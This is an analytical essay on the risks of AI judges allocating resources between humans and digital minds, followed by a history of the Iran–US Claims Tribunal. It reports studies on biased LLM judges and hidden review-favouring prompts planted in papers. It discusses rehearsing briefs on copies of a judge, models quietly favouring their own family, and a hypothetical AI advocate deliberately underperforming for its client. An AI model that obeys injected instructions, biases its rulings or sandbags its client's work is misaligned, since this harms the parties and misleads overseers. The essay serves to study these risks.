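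Language models also tend to favour whichever option comes first. Llama picked the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. The researchers therefore showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This stops the order from creating a false preference, but it can make a real one look weaker. Suppose a model picks the first option in 80% of cases regardless of content, and in the other 20% picks the machine-written text nine times out of ten. Averaged over both orders, it picks the machine-written text 58% of the time, which looks like a mild preference.

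### Shared style or own text

The same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them, so the data can also show whether each model preferred its own writing. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) compared how often models chose their own text with how often they chose one another's. For products, the figures were 78.8% and 77.5%. Across all three types of item, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. All five models picked GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, so they seem to share a taste for machine-written text. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question bears on its business, but the analysis uses the original study's public data.

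All five models date from 2024 or earlier. More recent work suggests the same thing, though it didn't repeat the experiment exactly. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study in which Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of their preferences when selecting web content.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues linked it to a model's ability to recognise its own summaries. Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation the same year, that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model usually finds its own text predictable, so it could score that text highly without recognising it.

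The newer results are mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding the writers' names removed only about 8% of this bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted when judges had to apply written criteria, and that it was stronger for outputs the judge identified as its own. But according to Żatuchin's review, when Yang and colleagues gave 20 judges pairs of texts of equal quality, eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down.

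Comparing answers of equal quality is important here because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for confusing this preference with bias, and according to Żatuchin, only about half of the reported cases of bias held up under the paper's check.

For an allocator, a preference for related models could matter more than a preference for its own text. In one 2026 experiment that Żatuchin reviews, judges never scored their own output, but they still scored models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher. Digital minds that shared a base model with the allocator might win a few more cases than other digital minds with equally good arguments. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found a similar preference when models screened résumés, and cut it by more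 than half with simple measures aimed at self-recognition.

### A hundred equal disputes

Suppose an AI judge hears 100 disputes between a town and a group of digital minds, and both sides have equally good arguments in each. Human lawyers write the town's briefs, while the digital minds submit machine-written ones. If the judge picks the machine-written brief in 60% of these cases, the digital minds win 60 disputes instead of the 50 a fair judge would have given them.

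If the town also has a language model write its briefs, each side wins 50 of the 100 disputes. The town should pay for this if it costs less than the ten extra wins are worth. Laurito and colleagues call such a cost a "gate tax" because people have to pay it to get a fair hearing. Only the humans would pay it in these disputes, since the digital minds presumably already write like machines. A village that couldn't afford the tool would keep losing 60 to 40.

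Even if AI systems write for both sides, each side gets 50 only if the judge rates their prose equally. The models in the experiment chose AI product descriptions over human ones much more often when GPT-4 had written them than when GPT-3.5 had, so the side with the better AI writer would probably keep an advantage.

The bias can also favour humans, because it is towards text written by a language model, whichever side submits it. If the town's lawyers used a language model and the digital minds submitted only raw logs, the same judge might well give the town 60 and the minds 40.

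The order of the briefs also matters. In the runs that Żatuchin could check, a typical model reversed its choice on 40% of items when the two descriptions swapped places. At that rate, 40 of the 100 disputes would depend on which brief comes first, and each side would win 20 of them on average over both orders. To win 60 overall, the minds would have to win 40 of the other 60, or two-thirds of the disputes that the text decides. An allocator that heard every dispute in both orders would notice the 40 unstable ones, but it would need another rule to settle them. If it used the default division, all 40 would go to whichever side the default favours.

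### Trading AI well-being against human well-being

A model's preference for machine-written prose doesn't show how it would weigh a digital mind's suffering against a human's. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure this more directly. They described two states of the world, asked the model which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question many times, with the options in both orders, then looked for the numerical values, called utilities, that would best predict the answers.

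Their method gives each outcome an average utility μ (mu) and a variance σ² (sigma squared), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Φ (phi) converts the gap between the averages into a probability. With no gap the probability is 50%. If the two variances add up to 1, a gap of 0.7 makes it about 76%.

To compare different goods, the researchers varied the quantity N of each and fitted a curve:

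U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

The study measured well-being in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. It calculated exchange rates by finding the quantities of two goods that had equal utility on their utility curves. By this measure, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some humans. The same method implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

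Such ratios can look more extreme than the choices behind them. If the curves for AI and human well-being have the same slope a, and the AI curve is 0.7 higher, the exchange rate is e^(0.7/a). A year of AI well-being then counts for about two years of human well-being if a is 1, and about ten if a is 0.3. In both cases, the model picks the AI option about 76% of the time when the quantities are equal (again with variances that add up to 1). A ratio of ten to one may be that large only because the quantities hardly affect the model's answers.

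The format of the question matters too. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o about lives in different countries and added a neutral option, GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally. The experiment didn't compare AI systems with humans, but it casts doubt on any exchange rate based on forced choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models. When the format let them say that the options were equal or that it depended, they did so in 48% to 100% of cases.

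However, a neutral option doesn't always change a model's preferences much. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding one rarely shifted preferences by more than five percentage points, and that models that still picked a side had much the same leanings as before. An allocator could respond neutrally by splitting the electricity equally. But if a resource can't be divided, the allocator has to choose, and a leaning that appears only in forced choices would then affect the ruling.

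The evidence that models act on these preferences is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models picked their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models, using subjects such as countries and animals. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of new choices on average, but the paper also reports a gap between those preferences and the models' behaviour. The utilities are probably real regularities in how models answer forced-choice questions, but weak evidence of how an allocator would divide electricity.

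### Giving things up for other models

Experiments in which a model has to do something for another AI system come closer to an allocator's job. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, placed five recent models in seven such situations. In one, a model had filled a shared computer's job queue, and a second model couldn't start its work unless the first gave up some places. Averaged across the situations, Claude Opus 4.8 acted as if it cared about the other model's welfare 38% of the time, and the other four did so 27% to 32% of the time. The researchers work with Claude's maker, Anthropic, and caution that this behaviour may have other causes, such as a general habit of being helpful.

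The other model's label strongly affected whether Claude shared with it. In a task about sharing purchased resources, Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when the researchers labelled it Claude Opus 4.8, but gave them to a real Opus 4.8 in only 15% of cases when they labelled it GPT-5.5. Claude usually explained its choices in terms of efficiency or its own task and didn't mention the label, so an auditor reading only the explanations would have missed the bias.

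Claude was also far more likely to help when the other model expressed great distress. This tendency would be good in an allocator if the distress were real, but it would also give claimants a reason to exaggerate. Deliberate attempts to sway an AI judge are, however, a separate problem from its initial leaning.

In the queue and the purchasing task, helping hindered the model's own work, and no human claimant lost anything. These results therefore show that models sometimes behave as if other AI systems' interests count, but not that they would put those interests above a human's. Cassel and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which frontier models acted to protect other models.

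### Discounting AI interests

Training could equally make an allocator favour humans. A model trained to deny being sentient might treat other digital minds as non-sentient too, and give their claims little weight. If digital minds do have welfare, the allocator would be biased against them despite being a digital system itself.

In some experiments, models do treat AI systems worse than humans. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2024 study of trust games, in which one player sends money to another in the hope of getting some back. Most models sent less to AI players than to humans, but this may reflect a prediction that AI players would return less rather than a judgement that their interests matter less. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, used the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Choices varied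 by model, by the amount at stake and by whether the opponent was human or AI.

Labelling a text as AI-written can also lower an AI judge's opinion of it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had AI judges choose between human and AI versions of literary passages. They picked the AI version about half the time without labels, 37% to 41% of the time when the label correctly named an AI as the author, and 61% to 63% of the time when it wrongly named a human. Calling the author "an award-winning AI" didn't help. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) likewise found that judges gave higher scores to text under human names than under the names of AI models.

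These judges were rating prose, so a low score for an AI author doesn't mean they would give less weight to an AI's suffering. The experiments also can't show that training a model to deny having interests causes the bias, because none of them compared a model before and after such training.

Mazeika and colleagues showed that retraining can change a model's preferences. They trained a model to match the views of a simulated citizens' assembly built from US census data, and the model's political bias fell, including in situations the training hadn't covered. If an allocator's founders used the same method, they would have to decide whether to give digital minds seats in the assembly.

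Opposite biases can also cancel out. Suppose digital minds would win 50 of 100 evenly matched disputes under an unbiased allocator. A bias towards machine-written prose raises that to 60, and a bias against AI interests lowers it by ten. An auditor who looked only at the results would see an even split and might call the allocator fair. If the town then started using a language model to write its briefs, the digital minds would lose their advantage in style and win only 40. To detect the biases beforehand, the auditor would have to vary writing style and type of claimant separately while keeping the facts of each dispute the same.

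## Hidden instructions and persuasion: how parties sway an AI judge

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) revealed that researchers had hidden instructions to AI systems in their own papers. The instructions, which a language model would read but human readers could not see, were to write a favourable review. The papers had not yet been through peer review, in which other researchers judge whether a paper deserves to appear in a journal or at a conference. Those who hid the instructions evidently thought some reviewers might hand the job to a chatbot.

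Nikkei Asia counted 17 such papers, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18. The journal Nature also found 18, according to Smithsonian Magazine, but its list covered 44 institutions in 11 countries, probably because it counted every author's affiliation. The true number may be much higher. Lin points out that an author could hide an instruction in the version submitted to a conference, which the public never sees, and remove it before posting the paper online.

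The authors' institutions disagreed about whether this was wrong. The Decoder reported that a professor at KAIST in South Korea called it unacceptable and said one paper would be withdrawn, while Waseda University in Japan defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin disagrees with Waseda. He argues that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by making the model review a completely different paper, whereas all 18 papers contained hidden requests for praise. But many used nearly identical wording, so Lin suspects that some authors copied the trick from one another, and he calls it a questionable research practice rather than assuming malice.

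Such instructions can work very well. Lin cites research in which inserted text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99. But in his own test, the instructions had no effect when he explicitly asked the model for critical comments, so how well they work depends partly on what the reviewer asks for.

Publishers have responded inconsistently. Elsevier bans AI from peer review, while Springer Nature allows limited use if reviewers disclose it. Lin thinks a general ban would fail because reviewers are overworked and nobody can reliably detect AI assistance. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence instead uses AI openly, giving every paper an AI review alongside the human ones starting with its 2026 conference. The AI review has no score, and senior committee members see it first. An author who fooled the AI would therefore gain much less than one who fooled a reviewer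 secretly relying on a chatbot.

An AI allocator could have the same weakness, because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the parties' documents as one stream of text, and it can follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. In the electricity dispute, the digital minds could hide an instruction to rule for them in their logs. Lin suggests comparing the text a computer extracts from a document with the text visible on the page, which would catch most simple attempts. The allocator's operator could also strip every filing down to plain text and give the other side exactly what the allocator will read. But somebody would have to read that text, and the town's lawyers might not get through ten thousand pages of logs in two days.

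### Persuasive wording

A party can also try to persuade an AI judge openly. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with mathematics, where polite or pleading language should not affect the score. They had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors and asked 14 AI judges to score them from 0 to 5. They then added seven kinds of persuasive sentences, such as flattery, appeals to pity, and claims that the judge had approved similar reasoning before, and had the judges score the solutions again.

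The claim about earlier approval had the strongest effect. In the largest case, it raised the average score GPT-3.5 gave to wrong solutions on one set of problems from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5, a modest increase of 8%. GPT-3.5 already gave these solutions high scores without any persuasion.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge they tested is vulnerable, but their results for GPT-4o are less clear. They tried seven persuasion techniques on six sets of problems, and the average score GPT-4o gave fell in 28 of the 42 combinations. Saying that most people agreed with the solution lowered the score on all six sets. So a party that picked its technique at random would probably hurt its own case before this judge, though one that knew which techniques worked on GPT-4o could still gain a little.

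Persuasion may matter more when the two sides are close. Hwang and colleagues had another model, Qwen 2.5, compare pairs of solutions to 100 problems. Without persuasion, the first solution won 36% of the time, the second won 41%, and the rest were ties. When the first solution came with the claim about earlier approval, it won 42% and the second won 40.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from ties. Many of the disputes that reach an allocator would presumably be close, since parties tend to settle the obvious ones.

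Simple countermeasures did not help much. When Hwang and colleagues told the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion, the effect shrank for some techniques and persisted for others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the bias worse, because the persuasive language carried over into its reasoning.

The models discussed above date from 2025 or earlier. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) used 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, as simulated jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. Each model decided cases with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, about 68% to 86% of decisions stayed the same. For 15 of the 20 models, the statements made the average verdict harsher. Claude Opus 4.6 became more lenient in about 8% of decisions and harsher in about 14%, while Gemini 3 Flash became more lenient in 15% and harsher in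 5%.

Wu's models were playing jurors with invented backgrounds and political views, so they may have been imitating how such people would react. An allocator that isn't playing a role might behave differently. Still, the results suggest that a digital mind could easily hurt its case by simply pleading for electricity, and that a tactic that works on one model may backfire on another.

### Precedent and sympathy

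In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) compared an AI judge with human judges. They used a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed for an experiment on human judges. The appeal has four versions, in which the defendant seems either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either follows precedent or departs from it. Comparing how often judges affirm the decision in each version shows whether precedent and sympathy for the defendant influence them.

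Thirty-one US federal judges had already taken the test. Sympathy influenced their decisions, and precedent had much less effect. Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy didn't, much as with law students who had taken the same test. Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, for example by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that they had the chatbot Claude draft and then lightly edited, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts but dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

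Posner has since described a second experiment, in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, while the AI models applied the rules without a mistake, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Posner does not think this makes the models better judges, because he values a human judge's ability to depart from a rule that would give an unjust result.

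Indifference to sympathy would remove one way to influence an allocator, but a strong attachment to precedent would add another. Capture requires a lasting shift, so persuading a judge in one case doesn't count. But if the allocator follows its own past rulings, a party can turn one success into many. The owner of the data centre might settle every dispute it expected to lose and fight only those where the facts favoured it. After a few years the allocator's precedents would mostly favour data centres, and by applying them faithfully it could rule against a town with a much stronger case.

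### The quality of the advocate

A more direct way to test whether arguments sway an AI judge is to keep the case the same and change who argues it. A judge that looked only at the merits would be unaffected by the change. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) ran this test on real appeals from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States. In each of 20 set-ups, two AI advocates argued opposite sides and a third model acted as judge.

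None of the judges met that standard. The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, according to beSpacific's extract of *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. These effects are much larger than those Hwang and colleagues got by adding a sentence of flattery.

Part of the advantage may be legitimate, since a better advocate finds better arguments. In eight further trials, two copies of the same advocate model faced each other, and only one received the arguments from the original case. That copy won more often in all eight, although the difference was statistically convincing for GPT-4o and not for GPT-5.1. The judges were probably responding to legal substance as well as style, but a town with a good case could still lose because it had a poor advocate.

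### What digital parties could do more cheaply

Digital minds might have three advantages in such a contest. They could rehearse on copies of the judge, file far more material than humans, and learn the judge's weaknesses quickly. The evidence is stronger for some of these advantages than for others.

Rehearsal is the most worrying of them in principle. A human lawyer can practise only on a substitute for the judge, and AI systems are not yet good substitutes, at least for human judges. *Facts & Fictions* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, tested AI systems that simulate justices' questions in oral argument. Even the best covered at most 41% of the detailed issues that the real justices raised, and the simulators almost never produced hypothetical questions.

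A party could test its briefs on a copy of an AI judge, which would be an exact substitute for the original. Suppose one in every 500 versions of a brief triggers a mistaken ruling. A lawyer who tries five drafts has a 1% chance of finding one, while a party that tries a thousand on a copy has an 86% chance and can rerun the successful draft several times to make sure it wasn't luck. None of these experiments tried this on an AI judge in a legal dispute, but the results from Hwang and colleagues make it plausible, because judges reacted quite differently to sentences that should all have been irrelevant.

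Keeping the allocator's weights secret would make rehearsal harder. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* notes that some institutions may prefer models they can run on their own machines for privacy. Open-weight models allow this, but anyone can download them, so a court that chose one for privacy would also let every party practise on it. Even a secret model might behave enough like public ones that practising on those would help.

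The best evidence on volume comes from experiments on people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and humans try to change people's opinions on British policy questions by text. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters. In a separate experiment, each person could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

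The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at noticing false claims.

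These findings don't come from tests of AI judges. An allocator can read a thousand pages without getting tired, and it might check claims that a person would let pass. The findings apply more directly to the humans around an allocator, such as the auditors who examine it and the legislators who could amend its charter. Even in people, the AI's effect faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later. A party that wanted a lasting change in opinion would probably have to keep talking to people.

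The evidence that digital parties would learn faster is even weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed how the winning AI would have replied at any point. They improved by an average of one percentage point, which could have been chance. This suggests that humans may be slow to copy an AI's methods, but it doesn't show how fast an AI would learn to exploit a judge. But speed of thought could matter a great deal. Digital minds running at a thousand times human speed would have more than five subjective years to prepare in the two days before the ruling on the electricity.

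### A contest of effort

A simple economic model shows how much cheap effort could be worth. In a Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Let the ruling be worth V to each side. Humans put in h units of effort, at a cost of 1 per unit. Digital minds put in d units, at a cost of c per unit. On average, the humans gain

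V × h/(h + d) − h,

and the digital minds gain

V × d/(h + d) − c × d.

Each side keeps adding effort until the last unit costs exactly as much as it brings in. Differentiating each expression with respect to that side's own effort gives two conditions:

V × d/(h + d)² = 1

V × h/(h + d)² = c

Dividing the first by the second gives d/h = 1/c. If effort costs the digital minds a tenth of what it costs humans, c is 1/10, so the digital minds put in ten times as much effort as humans and win 10/11 of the time, or about 91%. If effort costs both sides the same, each wins 50% of the time.

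The two sides spend equal sums in both cases. If the ruling is worth 60 units, each side spends 15 when their costs are equal and about 5 when the digital side has its tenfold advantage. The humans lose because their money buys a tenth as much argument, and at that disadvantage it isn't worth spending more. Because the two sides spend the same amount, an auditor who compared their legal bills would not detect the imbalance.

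The model doesn't account for which side is right. Suppose the town has the better case, so that each unit of its effort counts three times as much as a unit from the digital minds. The minds still put in ten times the effort, so the town wins 3/13 of the time, or 23%. Each unit of the town's effort would have to count ten times as much to give it an even chance.

It also assumes that ten times the effort carries ten times the weight, which is probably too strong. A second hundred pages usually adds less than the first. If weight grows only with the square root of effort, so that four times the effort counts double, the digital minds' tenfold advantage gives them 76% rather than 91%.

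The experiment with AI advocates offers a rough check. A stronger advocate that wins 58% to 71% of the time has 1.4 to 2.4 times its opponent's weight. The model's 91% is comparable only to the most lopsided match, in which the strongest advocate faced the weakest before an easily persuaded judge. The comparison can't confirm the model, because those advocates differed in skill rather than in the cost of their effort, but it suggests that 91% is near the upper end of what an AI judge would allow.

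### AI advocates for humans

Humans can hire AI advocates too. If that made their costs equal to the digital side's, both sides would return to 50% in the model.

Costs might not become quite equal. Courts increasingly receive AI-written filings that cite cases which don't exist, and they have penalised some of the people who submitted them. A careful human client would therefore pay somebody to check the AI advocate's work. If this made human effort twice as expensive as digital effort, the digital minds would win two-thirds of the disputes, which is far less than 91% but still leaves the humans at a clear disadvantage.

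It is harder to ensure that the advocate is loyal to its human client. A human lawyer who deliberately argues badly can lose a licence and a reputation, but an AI system has neither. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everybody has equal access to persuasive AI, the companies supplying it could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In the electricity dispute, the supplier of the town's advocate might also sell computing services to the data centre. The supplier could make the advocate slightly less thorough in cases about electricity, so that the town's brief reads well but omits the best argument.

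The advocate's own leanings are a separate risk. Cassel and colleagues found that Claude shared more resources with another model when that model was labeled as Claude. This is far from showing that an AI advocate would betray a human, and none of the experiments here compared how well an advocate argues for human and digital clients. But it is a reason to avoid an advocate built from the same base model as the opponents, since the town can easily do so.

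A disloyal advocate could do a lot of damage without refusing to work. If effort costs both sides the same, the town would normally win half its disputes. If its advocate quietly puts in only half the effort the town pays for, the town wins a third. Over 100 disputes, it would lose about 17 that it would otherwise have won, and it could mistake each loss for bad luck.

The town could test for this before hiring an advocate. It would take 100 old, evenly matched disputes and have the advocate argue each one twice against the same opponent, once for the town and once for the digital minds. If the advocate won 50 times for the minds and only 33 times for the town, either the advocate or the judge would be biased. Running another supplier's advocate through the same disputes would help show which. The test would miss an advocate that argued well during testing but badly in real cases, so the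 town would also want a human lawyer to read the losing briefs.

### Opposed advocates and the truth

Some people hope that competition between advocates will help the judge reach the right answer, as well as even out the two sides' chances. In a debate, each side has a reason to expose the other's errors, so a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone might recognise it once an opponent points it out. If so, better advocates on both sides would lead to more accurate rulings.

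*The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026) gives this idea modest support. AI advocates argued over questions about contracts for two rounds, and adding an AI judge made the answers more accurate in all three set-ups. This is good evidence for having a judge, but it doesn't show that the debate itself helped, because the advocates debated both with and without the judge.

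The results with real appeals are less encouraging, because the stronger advocate had an advantage before every judge, even though each heard both sides. Having an opponent therefore doesn't cancel out differences in skill, though it might still remove the most obvious falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people don't notice false claims, but their persuaders had no opponent. Their finding may be too pessimistic for a hearing where somebody is paid to point out false claims.

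Debate also works better when a claim can be checked. If the data centre claims to have no idle machines, the town's advocate can ask for an inspection to find out whether that's true. If the digital minds claim that running at 60% speed is agony, the town's advocate can offer other explanations for their reports but can't produce a measurement that settles the matter. The allocator would then probably have to decide based on which advocate is more convincing, so their skill would count most.

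### Limits on filings

A tribunal can also limit how much each side may submit. In the contest above, with a ruling worth 60 units, the digital minds put in about 50 units of effort and the humans about 5. If the rules capped each side at 5 units, both would use the full allowance and each would win half the time. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that limits on length and speed removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters. The people in that study were not judges, but auditors and legislators could reasonably adopt similar limits when hearing from both sides.

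A party limited to five pages can still test a thousand versions of them on a copy of the judge. The limit might even make testing more valuable, because choosing the right five pages would be the only way left to gain an advantage. The tribunal could give both sides the same number of attempts on a sealed copy. It could also keep several models and pick one at random on the day of the hearing, so that a brief tuned to one model's quirks might fail on another. This would help less against a weakness that all the models shared.

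The tribunal would also have to decide who the limit applies to. If each claimant may file five pages and the data centre holds a million digital minds, they may file five million pages, most of which could be near-copies. If the limit applies to each side, the minds must choose who speaks for them, and a few thousand who suffer badly at low speed might not be mentioned. A reasonable compromise would be a fixed allowance for each side, plus extra pages for any group that can show its situation is different. The allocator would then have to rule on who deserves the extra pages, and groups on both sides would have a reason to exaggerate how different their situations are.

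## The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal: shared control between opponents

Limits on filings help only if both sides accept whoever enforces them. In January 1981 Iran and the United States agreed on a body to rule on their disputes, even though Iran was holding 52 Americans hostage and the United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets. That body, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague, still hears cases today. Its cases concern contracts, property and the 1981 agreement itself. Few other tribunals have been jointly controlled by two hostile parties for so long.

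### The exchange of 1981

Neither government trusted the other to act first, so Algeria served as intermediary. Both accepted the terms that Algeria set out in two declarations, together known as the Algiers Accords. Under the first, the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), the United States moved about $7.955 billion of Iranian assets into escrow, where a third party held them. The escrow bank would release the assets once Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran. Until then, either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice, and the assets would go back to the United States.

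Iran received about $2.87 billion of this money. The bank sent $3.667 billion to repay loans from groups of banks and kept $1.418 billion for disputed debts.

The United States also agreed to end its citizens' lawsuits against Iran in American courts and to lift the court orders that tied up Iranian property. American claimants therefore needed the tribunal to hear their claims and a special bank account to collect from.

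### Nine members and an outsider

The second declaration, the Government of Algeria's *Claims Settlement Declaration* (1981), lets Iran and the United States each appoint three of the nine members. Those six choose the other three, who come from third countries, and make one of the three president. Each case goes to the full tribunal or to a chamber of three, with one member from each group. The two governments split the costs equally. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, chambers receive their cases by lot, so a party cannot steer a case to a friendly chamber.

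If the six cannot agree on a neutral member, an outside appointing authority chooses one. This procedure comes from the arbitration rules of a United Nations trade law commission, which the tribunal's *Tribunal Rules of Procedure* (2018) adopt with some changes. If the appointing authority resigns, the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, another institution in The Hague, can designate a new one. Neither government can therefore close the tribunal just by rejecting every candidate.

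The tribunal sits in The Hague, which keeps its members and files out of both countries' jurisdiction. The International Criminal Court also sits there, but this did not protect it from pressure through its technology suppliers.

Claimants filed about 1,000 claims for $250,000 or more and about 2,800 smaller ones before the deadline of 19 January 1982. Disputes between the two governments about the Accords have no deadline.

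### The security account

In August 1981 the United States transferred another $2.038 billion of Iranian money to a Dutch bank, the N.V. Settlement Bank. The bank put $1 billion of it into a security account and sent the rest to Iran, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000). Successful American claimants collected their awards from this account, so they did not have to ask Iran for the money. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to restore it to that level, and it could use the account's interest to do so. This duty lasts until the tribunal's president certifies that all awards against Iran have been paid.

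Iran refilled the account for many years. In November 1992, after some large awards, the balance fell to about $253.6 million, and this time Iran did not restore it. The United States brought a case, and Iran replied that only two private claims against it were left, for at most $62 million before interest, so the account already held more than enough. Iran also complained that the United States had no matching duty to set money aside for awards to Iran. The United States answered that with a fixed minimum, nobody had to guess how the remaining claims would end.

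In December 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had been breaking the rule since 1992. It did not order Iran to pay, because it expected Iran to comply, but Iran paid nothing. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) formally requested the money, while conceding that the tribunal had no power to enforce its decisions. It also rejected an American proposal to suspend Iran's own claims until Iran complied, because the tribunal had a duty to decide them.

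Iran told the tribunal that it had by then paid every award to American nationals. If so, the money already in the Dutch bank was enough to ensure payment, even though Iran broke its promise to add more.

No such account secures awards against the United States. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that the government could pay them from a standing fund for court judgments, provided the Attorney General certifies that payment is in the interest of the United States. An official of the losing party therefore has a say in whether the winner collects from that fund.

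### Forty-five years on

The remaining disputes are mostly between the two governments. In 2016 the United States agreed to pay Iran $400 million from an old account for military purchases, plus $1.3 billion in interest, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). In 2020 the tribunal ordered the United States to pay about $29 million and return some property, including a Stradivarius violin. Mondaq's *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip* says it is unclear how far the United States has complied. It adds that the tribunal heard the largest remaining case in 2019 and had not ruled on it by early 2026.

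Iran has since brought a new case over American military action and sanctions, according to the Iranian news agency ABNA's *Iran Sues the United States at the Hague Arbitration Court*. The case relies on the American pledge in the Accords not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs. The tribunal could not prevent the war between the two countries that began in February 2026, though it has outlasted it. That November, CNA's *Iran seeks US$290 billion in damages against the US* (2026) reported a much larger demand. No escrow account backs a claim of that size.

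### Pressure on the neutral members

Iran tried early on to remove Nils Mangård of Sweden, one of the neutral judges. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Re Judge N. Mangård* (1982) records the claim that a government could disqualify him by its own decision for not being neutral. The matter went to the appointing authority, and Mangård kept his seat. In September 1984 two Iranian members physically attacked him at the tribunal. Iran later replaced both men.

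Either government could have paralysed the tribunal if rulings had needed the consent of its own appointees. Shafeiei (1983), an Iranian member, accused his colleagues of "illegal acts" because they had issued awards while he was away and without his signature. He may have had a fair complaint about the procedure, but if his absence had been enough to stop an award, any member could have blocked a ruling by staying away.

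Documents collected by Caplan in *Iran-US Claims Tribunal Reports* show that Iran later challenged the tribunal's president, Krzysztof Skubiszewski, and two other members, while the United States challenged Judge Seifi. The appointing authority decided these challenges in 2010. Having an outsider decide protects a neutral judge from a party that wants to remove him, but it also gives the parties a reason to try to influence the outsider.

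### Who casts the deciding vote

Party-appointed arbitrators also sit on most tribunals that hear claims by foreign investors against governments. Albert Jan van den Berg, a Dutch arbitrator, surveyed about 150 published decisions in such cases. In 34 of them (22%), an arbitrator appointed by one party wrote a separate opinion, and that party had always lost at least part of the case. *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (van den Berg, 2015) gives the rate in ordinary commercial arbitration as about 8%.

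Charles Brower, who has been a judge at the Iran–United States tribunal, defends party appointments. In *The Death of the Two Headed Nightingale*, he argues that arbitration gets much of its legitimacy from letting the parties help choose who decides. He and a co-author also pointed out that 78% of the decisions had no dissent, and that a dissenter may disagree because he shares the outlook of the party that chose him. Van den Berg accepts that a shared outlook could explain some of the dissents, but not all.

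The numbers support van den Berg on this point. If a shared outlook made the loser's appointee nine times as likely to dissent as the winner's, the chance that all 34 dissenting opinions would come from the losing side would be only about 3%, so the real imbalance is probably greater. This doesn't prove that anybody acted dishonestly, since parties may be very good at choosing people who already agree with them.

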